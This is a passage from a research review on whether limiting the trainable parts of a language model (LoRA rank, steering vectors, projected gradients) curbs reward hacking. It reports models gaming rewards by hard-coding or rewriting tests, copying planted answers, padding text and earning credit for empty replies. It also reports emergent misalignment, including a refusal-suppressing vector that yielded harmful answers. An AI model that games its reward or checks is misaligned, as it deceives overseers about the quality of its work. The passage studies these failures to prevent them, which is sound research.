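|---|---|---|
| None, with random sampling | 0 | 14.3% |
| Always choosing the likeliest next token | 1 | 24.8% |
| Starting every answer with "To" | 1 token | about 25% |
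| Vector at the last layer | 3,584 | 29.4% |
| Vector at the best single layer | 3,584 | about 40% |
| Vectors at all 28 layers | 100,352 | 42.9% |
| Full fine-tuning | 7.6 billion | 43.8% |

The last-layer vector mainly made the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". Adding "To" by hand, without the vector, recovered about three-quarters of the vector's gain and more than a third of the gain from full fine-tuning. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the vector made "Step" more likely instead, and the effect was weaker. A vector one layer earlier also promoted words such as "calculations" in place of "solution", which may keep the model from finishing too soon.

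Simple changes like these don't explain all the gains. The best single-layer vectors gained far more than the last-layer one, and how they work is harder to trace. A vector's direction also mattered. When the researchers trained new vectors at two of the middle layers and required them to be at right angles to the originals, the new ones performed worse, which agrees with the linear model.

### Small controls with broad effects

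Research on harmful training data shows that training a few parameters can change a model's behavior well beyond the task it was trained on. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training a model to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Soligo, Turner and others produced the same effect later that year with a rank-1 LoRA adapter, according to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026). *Emergent misalignment on a budget* (2025) produced it by training an adapter on a single layer of a 32-billion-parameter model, although steering vectors derived from that adapter only partly reproduced the effect.

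In *One shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment too*, Dunefsky (2025) used only one training example to optimize a steering vector that would make a 14-billion-parameter model write a specific piece of harmful code, then applied the vector while the model answered open-ended questions. The model often refused to answer, so Dunefsky added a second vector to suppress refusals. With both vectors, the model gave harmful answers much more often, including some about enslaving humanity. The second vector alone had a much smaller effect. Yet the steered model had less than a one-in-a-million chance of writing the exact code the first vector was optimized to produce.

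Dunefsky suggests that tuning only a steering vector restricts the model so severely that a narrow behaviour is hard to learn and a broad one is easier. The training method may also have contributed, because it targeted a moderate probability of the harmful code instead of the highest possible.

In *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* (2025), the nonprofit FAR.AI tested the related idea that a restricted adapter can't easily learn a specific skill, so it amplifies a general character the model already has. The researchers trained adapters on insecure code at 18 ranks from 2 to 512. The adapters learned the task better as rank rose, but broad misbehaviour peaked at a rank of about 50 and then declined. The evidence is weak, because only about 2% of answers were misaligned and most of the effect came from two questions. The results also give some support to strict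 limits, since misbehaviour was low at the smallest ranks.

How far an intervention moves the model can matter more than how many parameters it tunes. Cao and colleagues built a steering vector from the average difference in activations between a model trained on insecure code and the original. Adding it to Qwen3.5-27B raised the share of coherent, harmful responses from 0% to 23% on one set of harmful requests and to 35% on another, slightly more than the insecure-code training did. They varied only one number, the multiplier on the vector, and misbehaviour stayed limited until the multiplier reached a critical value, then rose quickly.

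None of these experiments involved a reward model. Researchers chose the harmful behaviour and trained the model towards it, so the results show that tuning a few parameters can produce broad misbehaviour, but not that optimizing for reward would lead to it.

### Whether exploits need more parameters than skills

If a few parameters can capture most of the available improvement, a limit loose enough to keep the model useful may also leave room for exploits. Exploits might need more parameters than the intended skill does. In that case, a limit could block the exploit and keep the skill, but only if it allows enough parameters for the skill and too few for the exploit.

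Some exploits probably need more parameters. Supervised training worked badly with 13 parameters, apparently because they couldn't store the details of written solutions, and an exploit that relies on exact wording for each prompt would face the same problem. In Fort's experiments, dictating longer strings took proportionally more numbers. Other exploits take a long search to discover. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), a model looked for loopholes in rules while patches closed the ones it had found. Best-of-n and repeated prompting stayed close to what the original model wrote, while reinforcement learning kept finding new loopholes. Adding a KL penalty or periodically resetting the LoRA adapter only slightly slowed the discovery of new loopholes.

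The best-known exploits of reward models and AI judges seem to take far fewer parameters to learn. Zhao and colleagues' policy needed only an opening phrase to fool its judge. Sinii and colleagues' last-layer vectors also work mainly by changing how an answer opens, so a set of tunable parameters that can learn one of these changes can probably learn the other. Li and colleagues' rank-8 adapter did learn to exploit a judge by giving empty answers.

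Morris and colleagues suggest that their adapters may work partly by making the model write longer answers, which improves its reasoning and may take few parameters. A reward model with a length bias would reward the same change. In their runs on competition problems, models with larger adapters tended to write longer answers, so a tighter limit on parameters might reduce padding somewhat, but it might also reduce useful reasoning.

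There may be no value of k that blocks exploits this simple but still lets the model learn the skill. Such a value may exist for more elaborate exploits, but none of these studies measured how many parameters an exploit and a skill each need on the same model. Measuring this would require a reward the policy can exploit, a separate measure of true quality, and training runs that differ only in the number of trained parameters.

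## Training experiments: true quality as the trained part shrinks

No study appears to have tracked proxy and gold reward for adapters of several sizes trained against one learned reward model. Several related studies optimize a reward with a small trained part but measure something else. With the same training settings, a smaller adapter usually changes the policy less, which can prevent damage. But in the one study that compares a small control with a larger one at nearly the same proxy reward, people liked the results about equally. Small adapters have also learned to exploit flawed rewards.

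### Dropping the KL penalty

Sun and colleagues argued early on that a small adapter can replace a KL penalty. They took a 7-billion-parameter instruction-following model and a reward model trained on human preferences, both from the open project AlpacaFarm, and used PPO to train a rank-8 adapter with 16.7 million parameters. They compared the result with a policy that AlpacaFarm's developers had trained by full fine-tuning with a KL penalty.

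The researchers measured quality by having a panel of language models compare each policy's answers to 805 instructions with those of an older OpenAI model. They also asked the policies for biographies of 183 people and evaluated these with FActScore, a tool that splits a text into separate claims and checks each one.

| Policy | Win rate | Tokens per biography | Claims per biography | Claims that were correct |
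|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 37.0% | 121 | 19.3 | 39.7% |
| Full fine-tuning, KL penalty | 46.7% | 248 | 37.1 | 34.5% |
| LoRA, KL penalty | 47.5% | 171 | 26.7 | 39.4% |
| LoRA, no penalty | 48.2% | 218 | 33.9 | 38.4% |

Removing the penalty didn't lower the win rate, which was 46.7% with another version of the KL penalty. But the biographies became longer, and the number of false claims in each rose from about 16 to about 21. AI judges tend to favour longer answers, so the win rate may not fully reflect the harm. A penalty could still help, since the best LoRA policy, with a win rate of 49.8%, used one based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure related to KL.

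The factuality results are the better evidence that LoRA limits damage. The LoRA policy without a penalty made about 13 correct claims per biography, as many as the fully fine-tuned policy, and about three fewer false ones. However, the two policies differed in more than the number of trained parameters. Sun and colleagues trained the LoRA policy for 100 steps, while AlpacaFarm's policy was trained for the equivalent of 40, and the LoRA adapter changed only the attention matrices. Sun and colleagues also had no fully fine-tuned policy without the penalty.

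The adapter also did not keep the policy close to its starting point. By step 180, KL without a penalty was about six times its level under the standard penalty. Win rates were highest when KL was between 0.05 and 0.12 nats per token, or 10 to 24 nats for a 200-token answer. Best-of-n needs about 60,000 draws to reach 10 nats.

Win rates fell once KL exceeded 0.12 nats per token, but the proxy reward kept rising in proportion to √KL until KL reached about 0.16 nats per token (√KL ≈ 0.4). A policy with a rank-8 adapter therefore seems to have been overoptimizing between those two points. The range is approximate because both figures come from plots that pool many runs.

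### Why a small adapter moves less

In *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning* (2026), Rottman, Tonin and colleagues ran the comparison that Sun and colleagues couldn't. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model on GSM8K's arithmetic problems for 300 steps, using either a rank-16 adapter or full fine-tuning, each with and without a KL penalty. The reward was rule-based, with points for correct answers and proper formatting.

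Under full fine-tuning, the reward fell to zero without the penalty and ended at 3.0 with it. With LoRA, it ended just below 4.0 whether or not the penalty was used. Using LoRA instead of full fine-tuning cut KL about tenfold, while adding the penalty lowered it only modestly.

In this experiment, LoRA worked as a substitute for a KL penalty. But it prevented a breakdown in training, not exploitation, because the reward that collapsed was the one the optimizer was meant to raise. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, may also have caused the breakdown. All the runs used the same rate, and a rate that suits an adapter can be too high for full fine-tuning. Each configuration had only one run.

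Rottman and colleagues also varied the rank from 4 to 128 on three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. KL grew with rank and was about ten times higher at ranks of 64 and above than at 16 and below. Accuracy changed little. Without a penalty, Qwen scored 76.0% on GSM8K at rank 4 and 77.6% at rank 128, while Gemma improved from 48.2% to 52.3%. The higher KL did no visible harm, but the reward was mostly for correct answers, so the policy had little to exploit.

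They explain the link between rank and KL with a theorem about a one-layer model. If training changes no log-probability by more than μ, the KL divergence is at most μe^μ. To bound μ, they consider an adapter that starts at A₀ and B₀ and changes by ΔA and ΔB. For a typical input with w features, they get

μ ≤ √(rw) · (‖B₀‖‖ΔA‖ + ‖A₀‖‖ΔB‖),

where r is the rank and ‖M‖ is the most that a matrix M can stretch a vector. They take the factor √r as the reason that KL grows with rank.

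However, the proof doesn't need the factor √r. By definition, a matrix can't stretch any vector by more than ‖M‖, whatever its rank, so the inequality also holds without √r. Rank then matters only through the sizes of the matrices. The final bound depends on (2√r + √d_out + √d_in)², which grows by only 27% between rank 8 and rank 128 for a square matrix of width 4,096. The bound depends far more on the learning rate and the number of steps, and grows without limit as either increases. The theorem therefore supports a limit on distance when training is short and the learning rate is low, but it doesn't show that a low rank limits distance by itself.

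### One reward model, several adapter sizes

Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues (2024) come closest to plotting gold reward against adapter size, with a table in *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. For each task, they fixed one reward model and trained policies by full fine-tuning or with LoRA at different ranks. On text tasks, the adapters held less than 0.1% of the model's parameters. A larger language model then judged the results.

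The figures below are for PaLM 2 S, the largest of the three text models trained. The first column gives the share of replies the judge rated harmless, and the last gives the share of actions on a phone it rated correct. The other columns give win rates against a baseline.

| Trained part | Harmless replies | Helpful replies | Reddit summaries | Chat summaries | Phone control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
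| None | 75.5% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 77.7% |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 98.2% | 57.9% | 85.0% | 73.1% | 77.7% |
| LoRA, rank 4 | 96.7% | 60.1% | 84.2% | 73.9% | 84.5% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 97.7% | 58.3% | 85.7% | 73.4% | 85.4% |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 96.4% | 61.3% | 86.5% | 75.5% | 86.4% |
| Every weight | 96.6% | 63.0% | 87.0% | 73.2% | 81.6% |

True quality mostly stays level or rises slightly towards the bottom of the table, where more parameters are trained. If training more parameters caused much more harmful exploitation, quality should fall. The clearest exception is phone control, where full fine-tuning did worse than a rank-4 adapter. A rank-1 adapter achieved nearly all the gain in harmlessness and most of the gain in summarization, but no gain in phone control.

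These are final quality scores without the proxy reward each policy reached, so we can't tell from them how much exploitation occurred. Full fine-tuning might have raised the proxy reward much more than LoRA for the same quality. The judge also came from the same model family as the policies, so it may have shared some of their preferences. Sidahmed and colleagues checked its judgments against human judgments on 50 samples.

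In the smallest model tested, reinforcement learning lowered phone-control accuracy from 24.3% to 14.6% with a rank-16 adapter and to 11.7% with full fine-tuning. On Reddit summaries, the same model's win rate rose from 16.0% to 31.7% with the adapter and to 48.4% with full fine-tuning. Compared with full fine-tuning, the adapter reduced the loss on phone control by about a quarter but roughly halved the gain on summaries. This resembles the linear model, in which a restriction that isn't aimed at the reward model's errors shrinks real improvement too. The loss on phone control could also have come from unstable training instead of exploitation.

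Sidahmed and colleagues list reward hacking among the risks of parameter-efficient training. They suggest averaging the weights of several models as a possible remedy, and don't present small adapters as a protection.

### The same reward from 65 times fewer parameters

Image generation provides a cleaner comparison, because a small set of trained parameters and a larger one reached nearly the same score on a learned reward model. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, by Meral and colleagues, uses Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open image generator. Other researchers had already trained a rank-32 LoRA adapter for the generator, with 18.8 million parameters, to raise its images' scores from PickScore, a model that predicts which images people will prefer. Meral and colleagues froze the generator and used the same kind of reinforcement learning to train only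 steering vectors, with 0.29 million parameters in total.

The vectors achieved 103.6% of the adapter's gain in PickScore. In a study with 25 raters and 50 prompts, people preferred the steered images to the original generator's 62% of the time and to the adapter's 52% of the time, which isn't statistically distinguishable from 50%. With about 500 judgments per comparison, the study could have missed a difference of four or five points.

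The two controls were about equal in proxy reward and human preference, so they were presumably also about equal in exploitation. Cutting the number of parameters 65-fold did not visibly improve safety. But this is one comparison at one level of optimization, and the larger control was itself an adapter. People still preferred its images to the original generator's, so optimization had probably not gone far enough to do serious damage.

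Raising PickScore had the side effects of weakening the colours in the adapter's images, compared with the original generator's, and making different images for the same prompt look more alike. To test whether steering vectors could also produce these effects, Meral and colleagues trained separate sets of vectors to copy the outputs of two adapters. The table shows the side effects relative to the original generator, which has a value of 1.

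| Model | Gain in PickScore | Colour | Variety for the same prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter trained with a KL penalty | 1.56 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Vectors copying it | 1.42 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Adapter trained without a KL penalty | 1.69 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Vectors copying it | 1.61 | 0.38 | 0.46 |

The vectors reproduced the losses almost exactly, so 0.29 million parameters are enough to cause these losses. But the vectors were trained to imitate the adapters, and the table doesn't show whether vectors trained directly on PickScore would have the same side effects. The vectors copying the first adapter gained about as much as that adapter on two other models of human preference, which neither kind of training had used.

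The KL penalty changed the side effects more than the number of parameters did. Without it, the adapter gained 9% more PickScore, but its images kept only 38% of the original colour variation instead of 55%. This fading seems to be mostly a by-product and not the source of the reward, because giving the original generator's images a similar overall change in colour and tone recovered only 8% of the gain in PickScore.

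The vectors' direction mattered, since random vectors of the same lengths lowered PickScore by 4.7 points, while the copied ones raised it by 1.4. Meral and colleagues got 74% of the adapter's gain with 35,328 parameters by restricting the vectors to the most useful parts of the network and stages of image generation.

### When a large adapter fails to learn

Kazakov and Javat saw accuracy collapse from 79% at rank 1 to 5% at rank 128. It is clear from their reward scheme and training logs that the large adapter was failing to learn, not exploiting its reward, so the collapse doesn't show that small adapters are much safer.

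The rank-128 policy earned a low proxy reward, whereas an exploiting policy earns a high one for poor work. A correct answer was worth 1 point, and good formatting was worth up to 0.75. The rank-1 policy averaged about 0.79 points for correctness and presumably collected most of the formatting points as well. The rank-128 policy averaged only 0.05 points for correctness, so even with perfect formatting its total would have been just 0.80. In logs from a related set of runs, which used larger batches of answers for each update, accuracy at ranks 64, 128 and 256 stayed near zero throughout, so those adapters never started to learn.

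The number of parameters wasn't the cause either. Full fine-tuning trained more than 20 times as many parameters as the rank-128 adapter and scored 77%. The rank-64 adapter scored 73% in the main experiment but only 9% when the researchers doubled the batch size, which halved the number of updates in one pass through the data but left the parameter count unchanged.

The smaller decline between rank 1 and rank 64 means little, because results varied widely between runs. Three full fine-tuning runs that differed only in random seed scored between 64% and 78%. Kazakov and Javat used the same learning rate for every rank, and they acknowledge that tuning the settings for each rank could move the point of collapse.

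### Adapters that learned to cheat

Training even a small adapter on a flawed reward can make its answers much less accurate. *Better Call Reward* trained a rank-32 adapter on an 8-billion-parameter model to answer yes-or-no legal questions. The researchers deliberately rewarded only citations, legal jargon and length, and included a KL penalty. The average proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 during training, but accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50% to 7%.

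Most of that fall came from missing answers. The model gave an answer in the required format 90% of the time before training, but only 11% of the time afterwards. The reward kept increasing with length up to about 308 words, but the system cut off every response at 256 tokens. The policy learned to fill that space with legal-sounding text, which left no room for the final line with its answer. When the trained model did answer, it was right 66% of the time, up from 56% before training, but it gave only about 35 answers.

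The collapse is therefore weak evidence of the model's legal ability, and a higher token limit might have restored many of the answers. It is still exploitation, because the policy earned more reward by writing less useful text. A KL penalty and an adapter of modest size did not prevent it, though the penalty may have been too weak.

Li and colleagues trained a policy with a rank-8 adapter, and it learned to get credit for empty answers. The two cases show that exploitation can happen at ranks engineers commonly use. Neither study trained a larger or smaller part of the model for comparison.

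### Speed, scale and stopping point

In most of these studies, the small and large controls also moved at different speeds, so a small adapter can look safer just because it moves more slowly.

Suppose two adapters follow the same reward curves as they move away from the starting policy. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from that policy. The proxy reward equals d, and the gold reward equals d(1 − ½ ln d), a formula of the kind Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning. Each training step increases d by 0.01 for the larger adapter and by 0.005 for the smaller one.

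| Steps | Larger adapter: proxy | Larger adapter: gold | Smaller adapter: proxy | Smaller adapter: gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270 | 2.7 | 1.36 | 1.35 | 1.15 |
| 540 | 5.4 | 0.85 | 2.7 | 1.36 |
| 1,080 | 10.8 | −2.05 | 5.4 | 0.85 |

The larger adapter looks better after 270 steps and the smaller one looks better after 540, but their true quality is the same at equal proxy reward. If the operator trains the smaller adapter for twice as long, true quality will fall just as much.

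The learning rate is one reason for such differences in speed. Rottman and colleagues used the same learning rate and number of steps at every rank, so their larger adapters may have ended with a higher KL because their KL rose faster, not because the smaller adapters couldn't reach the same level.

The scaling factor has a similar effect. LoRA changes a weight matrix by (α/r)BA, where the engineer chooses α. With α at 1, the same A and B change the weights by a sixty-fourth as much as with α at 64. Sun and colleagues used 64 and report that reducing it to 1 lowered the win rate by about 6 points. By comparison, reinforcement learning had raised the win rate by only about 10 points, and LoRA and full fine-tuning differed by less than 1 point. Kazakov and Javat kept α at 32, so the multiplier α/r fell from 32 at rank 1 to 0.125 at rank 256.

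The choice of stopping point can also hide exploitation. AlpacaFarm's developers used win rates to choose which version of their policy to keep, and Sun and colleagues reported results at 100 steps because win rates levelled off around then. Both choices favour policies near their best measured quality, so the comparison can show which method reached the higher peak, but not how far quality would have fallen with further training.

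Plotting gold reward against proxy reward instead of training steps would remove most of the difference in speed. Each adapter size would still need its own learning rate, several runs, and enough training to pass its peak gold reward. Gao and colleagues' comparison of two policy sizes is no substitute, because even the smaller policy had 1.2 billion trainable parameters, about 70 times as many as Sun and colleagues' adapter.

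## Training experiments: limiting updates to chosen directions

The experiments described so far varied how many parameters an optimizer could tune, without choosing parameters that favour real improvement over exploitation. In the linear model, that choice matters more than the number. Deng and colleagues restricted reinforcement learning to directions found with clean data. True performance held up long after ordinary training had collapsed into cheating. However, they tested only one artificial loophole and didn't compare their directions with random ones. Other researchers have instead blocked the directions linked to cheating, and found that bad behaviour can return through the remaining directions.

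### Learning which directions to allow

The method of Deng and colleagues begins with a small number of supervised training steps on data without the loophole. For each weight matrix, they subtract the original weights from the new ones and split the difference ΔW into simple parts by singular value decomposition:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

In each part, vᵢ picks out a pattern in the matrix's input, uᵢ is the direction in which the output moves in response, and σᵢ is the strength of the effect. The parts run from strongest to weakest. Deng and colleagues keep the first K output directions, with K set to 1, 5 or 10, and then start reinforcement learning. At every step they replace the gradient G with

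G′ = α₁u₁u₁ᵀG + … + α_K u_K u_KᵀG, where αᵢ = σᵢ/(σ₁ + … + σ_K).

The term uᵢuᵢᵀG is the part of the gradient that moves the matrix's output along uᵢ. If three directions have strengths of 6, 3 and 1, the method multiplies their parts of the gradient by 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and discards the rest of the gradient.

This method restricts the directions of updates much more than the number of parameters. With K = 1, training can change each matrix's output along only one line, but it can still make that change respond to any input pattern. This is equivalent to a rank-1 LoRA adapter with B frozen and A trainable. If the method covers all seven large matrices in each of the model's 36 layers, it leaves about 840,000 trainable parameters at K = 1 and 8.4 million at K = 10. Morris and colleagues greatly improved a model's arithmetic scores by training only 13 parameters, so any protection against reward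 model exploitation is unlikely to come from a shortage of parameters.

The restriction may also be looser in practice than in the formula. Adam, the most common optimizer for language models, rescales each entry of the gradient separately. If this rescaling happens after the projection, the update will lie partly outside the chosen directions.

### A planted loophole

The test used a loophole designed for *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to detect cheating. The prompt for each mathematics problem includes the correct answer, disguised as a problem ID. The reward checker accepts only correct answers, but a policy can satisfy it by copying the ID. To measure true reward, researchers remove the loophole and check whether the policy can still solve the problems. Wang and colleagues found that a policy trained with the loophole failed when they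 removed the ID or replaced it with a wrong answer. The policy's written reasoning often looked sound, and in one example it made a mistake partway through but still reached the planted answer.

Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 24,379 of these problems and held out 1,498 for testing. They compared their method with ordinary reinforcement learning and with two methods that favour flat regions of the reward: gradient regularization and sharpness-aware minimization (SAM).

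| Method | Peak true reward | After one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularization | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| SAM | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Projection, K = 1 | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Projection, K = 5 | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Projection, K = 10 | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

Under ordinary training, the proxy reward levelled off near 0.9 within about 50 steps as the policy learned to copy. With K = 1, the reward didn't reach that level in 400 steps. With K = 5 or 10, the policy didn't learn to copy until about step 200.

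The two-epoch column makes the larger values of K look more effective than they were over the full run. Judging by the batch sizes, each step used 256 problems, so an epoch took about 95 steps and two epochs ended at about step 190, just before the policies with K = 5 and K = 10 began using the exploit. For those two settings, the projection delayed the exploit but didn't prevent it. Only the policy with K = 1 avoided it until the run ended at step 400, and it is unknown whether that would have continued with more training.

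Like a small adapter, the projection may look safer partly because it slows learning. With K = 1, the policy took at least eight times as long as ordinary training to reach a proxy reward of 0.9. If all learning were eight times slower, the policy at step 190 would match an ordinarily trained one at about step 24, which might not yet have learned to copy.

Anyone who can measure true reward can stop ordinary training at its peak of 0.505, and the best projected run peaked only 3.6 points higher, at 0.541. With 1,498 test problems, each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points, and picking the highest point on a noisy curve inflates the peak score. So the experiment is good evidence that projection makes the stopping point matter less, but weak evidence that it produces a better policy.

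### Three gaps in the comparison

Deng and colleagues describe their study as preliminary, and three gaps affect what it says about limiting an optimizer.

The clean data contain information about the true goal, because someone had to know which examples were free of the loophole. None of the competing methods used these data. One of them could have trained on the same examples, in extra supervised steps between reinforcement learning updates. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether the benefit comes from restricting directions or from having clean data.

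The exploit was also unusually easy to separate from the task. Clean problems contain no planted answer, so supervised training on them should not strengthen copying. A learned reward model's flaws are often harder to separate from real quality. For example, training on good solutions might well teach a policy to write longer answers. The clean directions would then include the one that exploits a length bias, and projecting onto them would leave that exploit open. We can't tell from this experiment how often this happens, because it didn't use a learned reward model.

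Finally, no comparison run limited updates to a random subspace of the same size. If random output directions had delayed copying just as long, the cause would be the restriction itself or slower training. If they had not delayed copying, or had stopped the policy from learning mathematics, the result would be due to the choice of clean directions.

The theoretical case for the clean directions has two weaknesses. Deng and colleagues build on Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), who reported in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* that the strongest part of each ΔW, scaled up to the size of the whole update, recovers about 99% of the reasoning gains from reinforcement learning. But this did not hold for models trained by supervised learning, which needed many more parts, and Deng and colleagues take their directions from supervised steps. A strong leading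 direction also isn't evidence of honest learning, because in a run that learns to cheat, that direction presumably carries the cheating.

Deng and colleagues also compared the leading direction at step 20 with the one at step 80. The average similarity was about 0.8 in a clean run and roughly 0.2 lower in a cheating run, where it fell below 0.1 in some layers. They interpret cheating as drift away from a stable path. However, the model learned to copy during those 60 steps of ordinary training, so the change of direction could reflect that learning rather than cause it.

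Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, come closer to testing restriction without clean data. Every ten steps, they replaced the accumulated update with its strongest part, so the direction came from the run itself. Reward on the training problems was clearly lower than in ordinary training, but accuracy on test problems was only slightly lower. Some of the benefit of a low-rank restriction may therefore not depend on having directions from clean data. But the experiment had no planted exploit, and the extra training reward that the restriction removed came from overfitting to particular problems, which can be detected with held-out problems anyway.

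Their results also suggest a drawback that Deng and colleagues didn't measure. Keeping only the strongest part of a finished update lowered scores on most tests of general knowledge, instruction following and safety. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the safety score fell from 86.6% to 82.2% and instruction following from 53.4% to 46.7%. Ye and colleagues conclude that the weaker parts preserve abilities outside mathematics. The lower scores could also come from scaling up the strongest part, which pushes the model much farther along one direction than training did.

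### Penalizing steepness instead

Gradient regularization penalizes steep gradients and restricts neither the number of parameters nor their directions. Ackermann and colleagues maximize

expected proxy reward − γ · |∇J|²,

where ∇J is the gradient of the expected proxy reward with respect to the policy's weights, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. To estimate the effect of the penalty, they compute the gradient twice, once at the current weights and once a small step further along the gradient. In one of their setups this raised the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which hardly matters beside the 7.4 seconds spent generating answers.

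Their reason is that true quality usually changes gradually. If two nearly identical answers get very different proxy rewards, at least one of the scores must be wrong. A policy on a sharp peak produces many such pairs, so the reward model is probably inaccurate there. The proof assumes continuous outputs with a meaningful distance between them, which text doesn't have, so most of the support for the claim comes from the experiments.

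Unlike Deng and colleagues, they tested learned reward models. They trained policies of three sizes on general instructions and measured how often GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the policies' answers to reference answers. GPT-4.1 Nano had also labelled the comparisons used to train the reward models. For the 3-billion-parameter policy, the win rate was 44% without a penalty, 53% with a KL penalty and 59% with gradient regularization. The two smaller policies improved less, but the methods ranked in the same order. In a test with a language model as the judge, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy's final arithmetic accuracy was 1.9% without a penalty, 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with gradient regularization. Every weight was trainable in these experiments, so reducing exploitation doesn't require tuning fewer parameters.

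Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method could favour exploits that still earn high reward when the weights change slightly. They saw no such case, but Deng and colleagues' loophole may be one, because copying an answer from the prompt works on every problem and probably still works after small changes to the weights. In that experiment, gradient regularization slowed the collapse and then failed completely, although a stronger penalty might have done better.

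### Blocking the directions of cheating

An engineer can also forbid certain directions and let the optimizer use the rest. This requires examples of cheating, whereas Deng and colleagues, who chose which directions to allow, needed examples of honest work.

Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed test on a finished model in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*. They gave Qwen3.5-27B programming tasks with deliberately corrupted tests that a program can pass only by cheating, for instance by hard-coding the expected outputs. Using 24 transcripts, they averaged the model's internal activations over sentences where it decided to cheat and, separately, over sentences where it declined to. They compared each average with the rest of the transcript, then took the difference between the two results as the cheating direction, v.

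They then blocked it in two ways. A constant push subtracts the same multiple of v from every activation h. A cap acts only when the activation's component along v exceeds a threshold c:

h ← h − max(0, v·h − c)·v.

They also trained vectors by gradient descent to make honest statements more likely than cheating ones. Each row of the table covers 60 attempts at the corrupted tasks and 60 at the originals.

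| Intervention | Cheated | Submitted honestly | Solved the original task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 60% | 75% |
| Moderate cap on the cheating direction | 3% | 72% | 77% |
| Strict cap | 0% | 85% | 73% |
| Constant push away from it | 0% | 78% | 77% |
| Trained vector, constant push | 0% | 92% | 82% |
| Trained vector, cap | 2% | 75% | 63% |
| Written instructions not to cheat | 2% | 78% | 77% |

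The drop in cheating is too large to be due to chance, but chance could explain most of the differences in solved tasks. The 90% confidence interval around the baseline's 75% runs from 65% to 83%. Written instructions worked about as well as steering, but most of the improvement disappeared when the researchers added a sentence to the user's message saying that rules against passing the tests didn't apply.

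The interventions carried over only partly to other kinds of tasks. On 309 requests in ordinary language that invited cheating, a constant push along the same direction lowered the cheating rate from 42% to 28%. A newly trained vector reduced it to 6%, but the share of degenerate answers rose from 4% to 11%.

The direction also captures things other than cheating. The model's activations when it decides to cheat are fairly similar to those when it decides not to (their cosine similarity is 0.35), probably because both occur when it is about to act. Meek and colleagues found that pushing the model away from cheating also pushes it towards finishing and submitting. That counts as honesty on an impossible task, but it could mean giving up early on a difficult one.

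The model's weights were frozen in all of these experiments. The results show that one direction can switch cheating off, but they don't show that blocking it would limit cheating while an optimizer was updating the weights to raise the reward.

### One direction can reveal cheating without controlling it

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, blocked a direction during training. They used reinforcement learning to train two small models on programming problems and let the models rewrite the tests. To find a "shortcut" direction, they used 60 pairs of sentences unrelated to programming. Each pair had one sentence about gaming a measure and one about honest work, and they averaged the differences in activations across the pairs.

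When a cheating answer was paired with an honest one, the cheating answer scored higher along the cheating direction 97% of the time. Directions for wordiness, formality and code style did little better than chance, at 51% to 57%. Training hardly changed the cheating direction, whose cosine similarity to the original stayed above 0.99.

Blocking the direction worked much less well. The table compares two methods that lower the reward of suspicious answers with one that removes the direction from the activations while the models write their training answers. Wu and Tang measured cheating when the models could rewrite the tests, and correct solutions when the tests were protected.

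| Training condition | Phi-4-mini: cheated | Phi-4-mini: solved | Llama-3.2-3B: cheated | Llama-3.2-3B: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Direction removed | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| Penalty from an AI judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Penalty for a high shortcut score | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| Tests protected during training | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

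The second and fourth rows use the same direction. Removing it left most of the cheating in place, while using it to decide which answers to reward cut cheating by at least three-quarters. Wu and Tang explain that the weights remain free to route around a blocked direction. They didn't trace such a route, and since they removed the direction only while the models were generating answers, the updates themselves may also have been free to use it. (They describe the shortcut score as coming from the last token of the prompt, which would be identical for all answers to a problem. Presumably they mean the last token of the answer.)

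*From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (Wilhelm and Kao, 2026) found a similar gap between detecting cheating and controlling it. Wilhelm and Kao trained adapters on different mixtures of ordinary examples and examples of cheating, then had the models act in a simulated household that offered dishonest options, such as choosing an easy grader. The adapter trained only on cheating had the highest average score on an activation-based cheating detector, but the adapter trained on an even mixture took dishonest actions much more often, at a rate of 45%. Steering against the cheating direction helped only some of the mixed adapters.

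Penalizing cheating in the reward does not restrict the direction of updates, and it can work well. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compares three such methods on a 4-billion-parameter model: penalizing answers that a monitor flags, giving them negative rewards, and inoculation prompting, which requests the bad behaviour during training to make it less likely when it is not requested. The best versions performed about as well as models trained without a loophole. Results varied between runs. Deng and colleagues' table does not show variation between runs, which is a reason for caution about their figures.

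### How an exploit comes back

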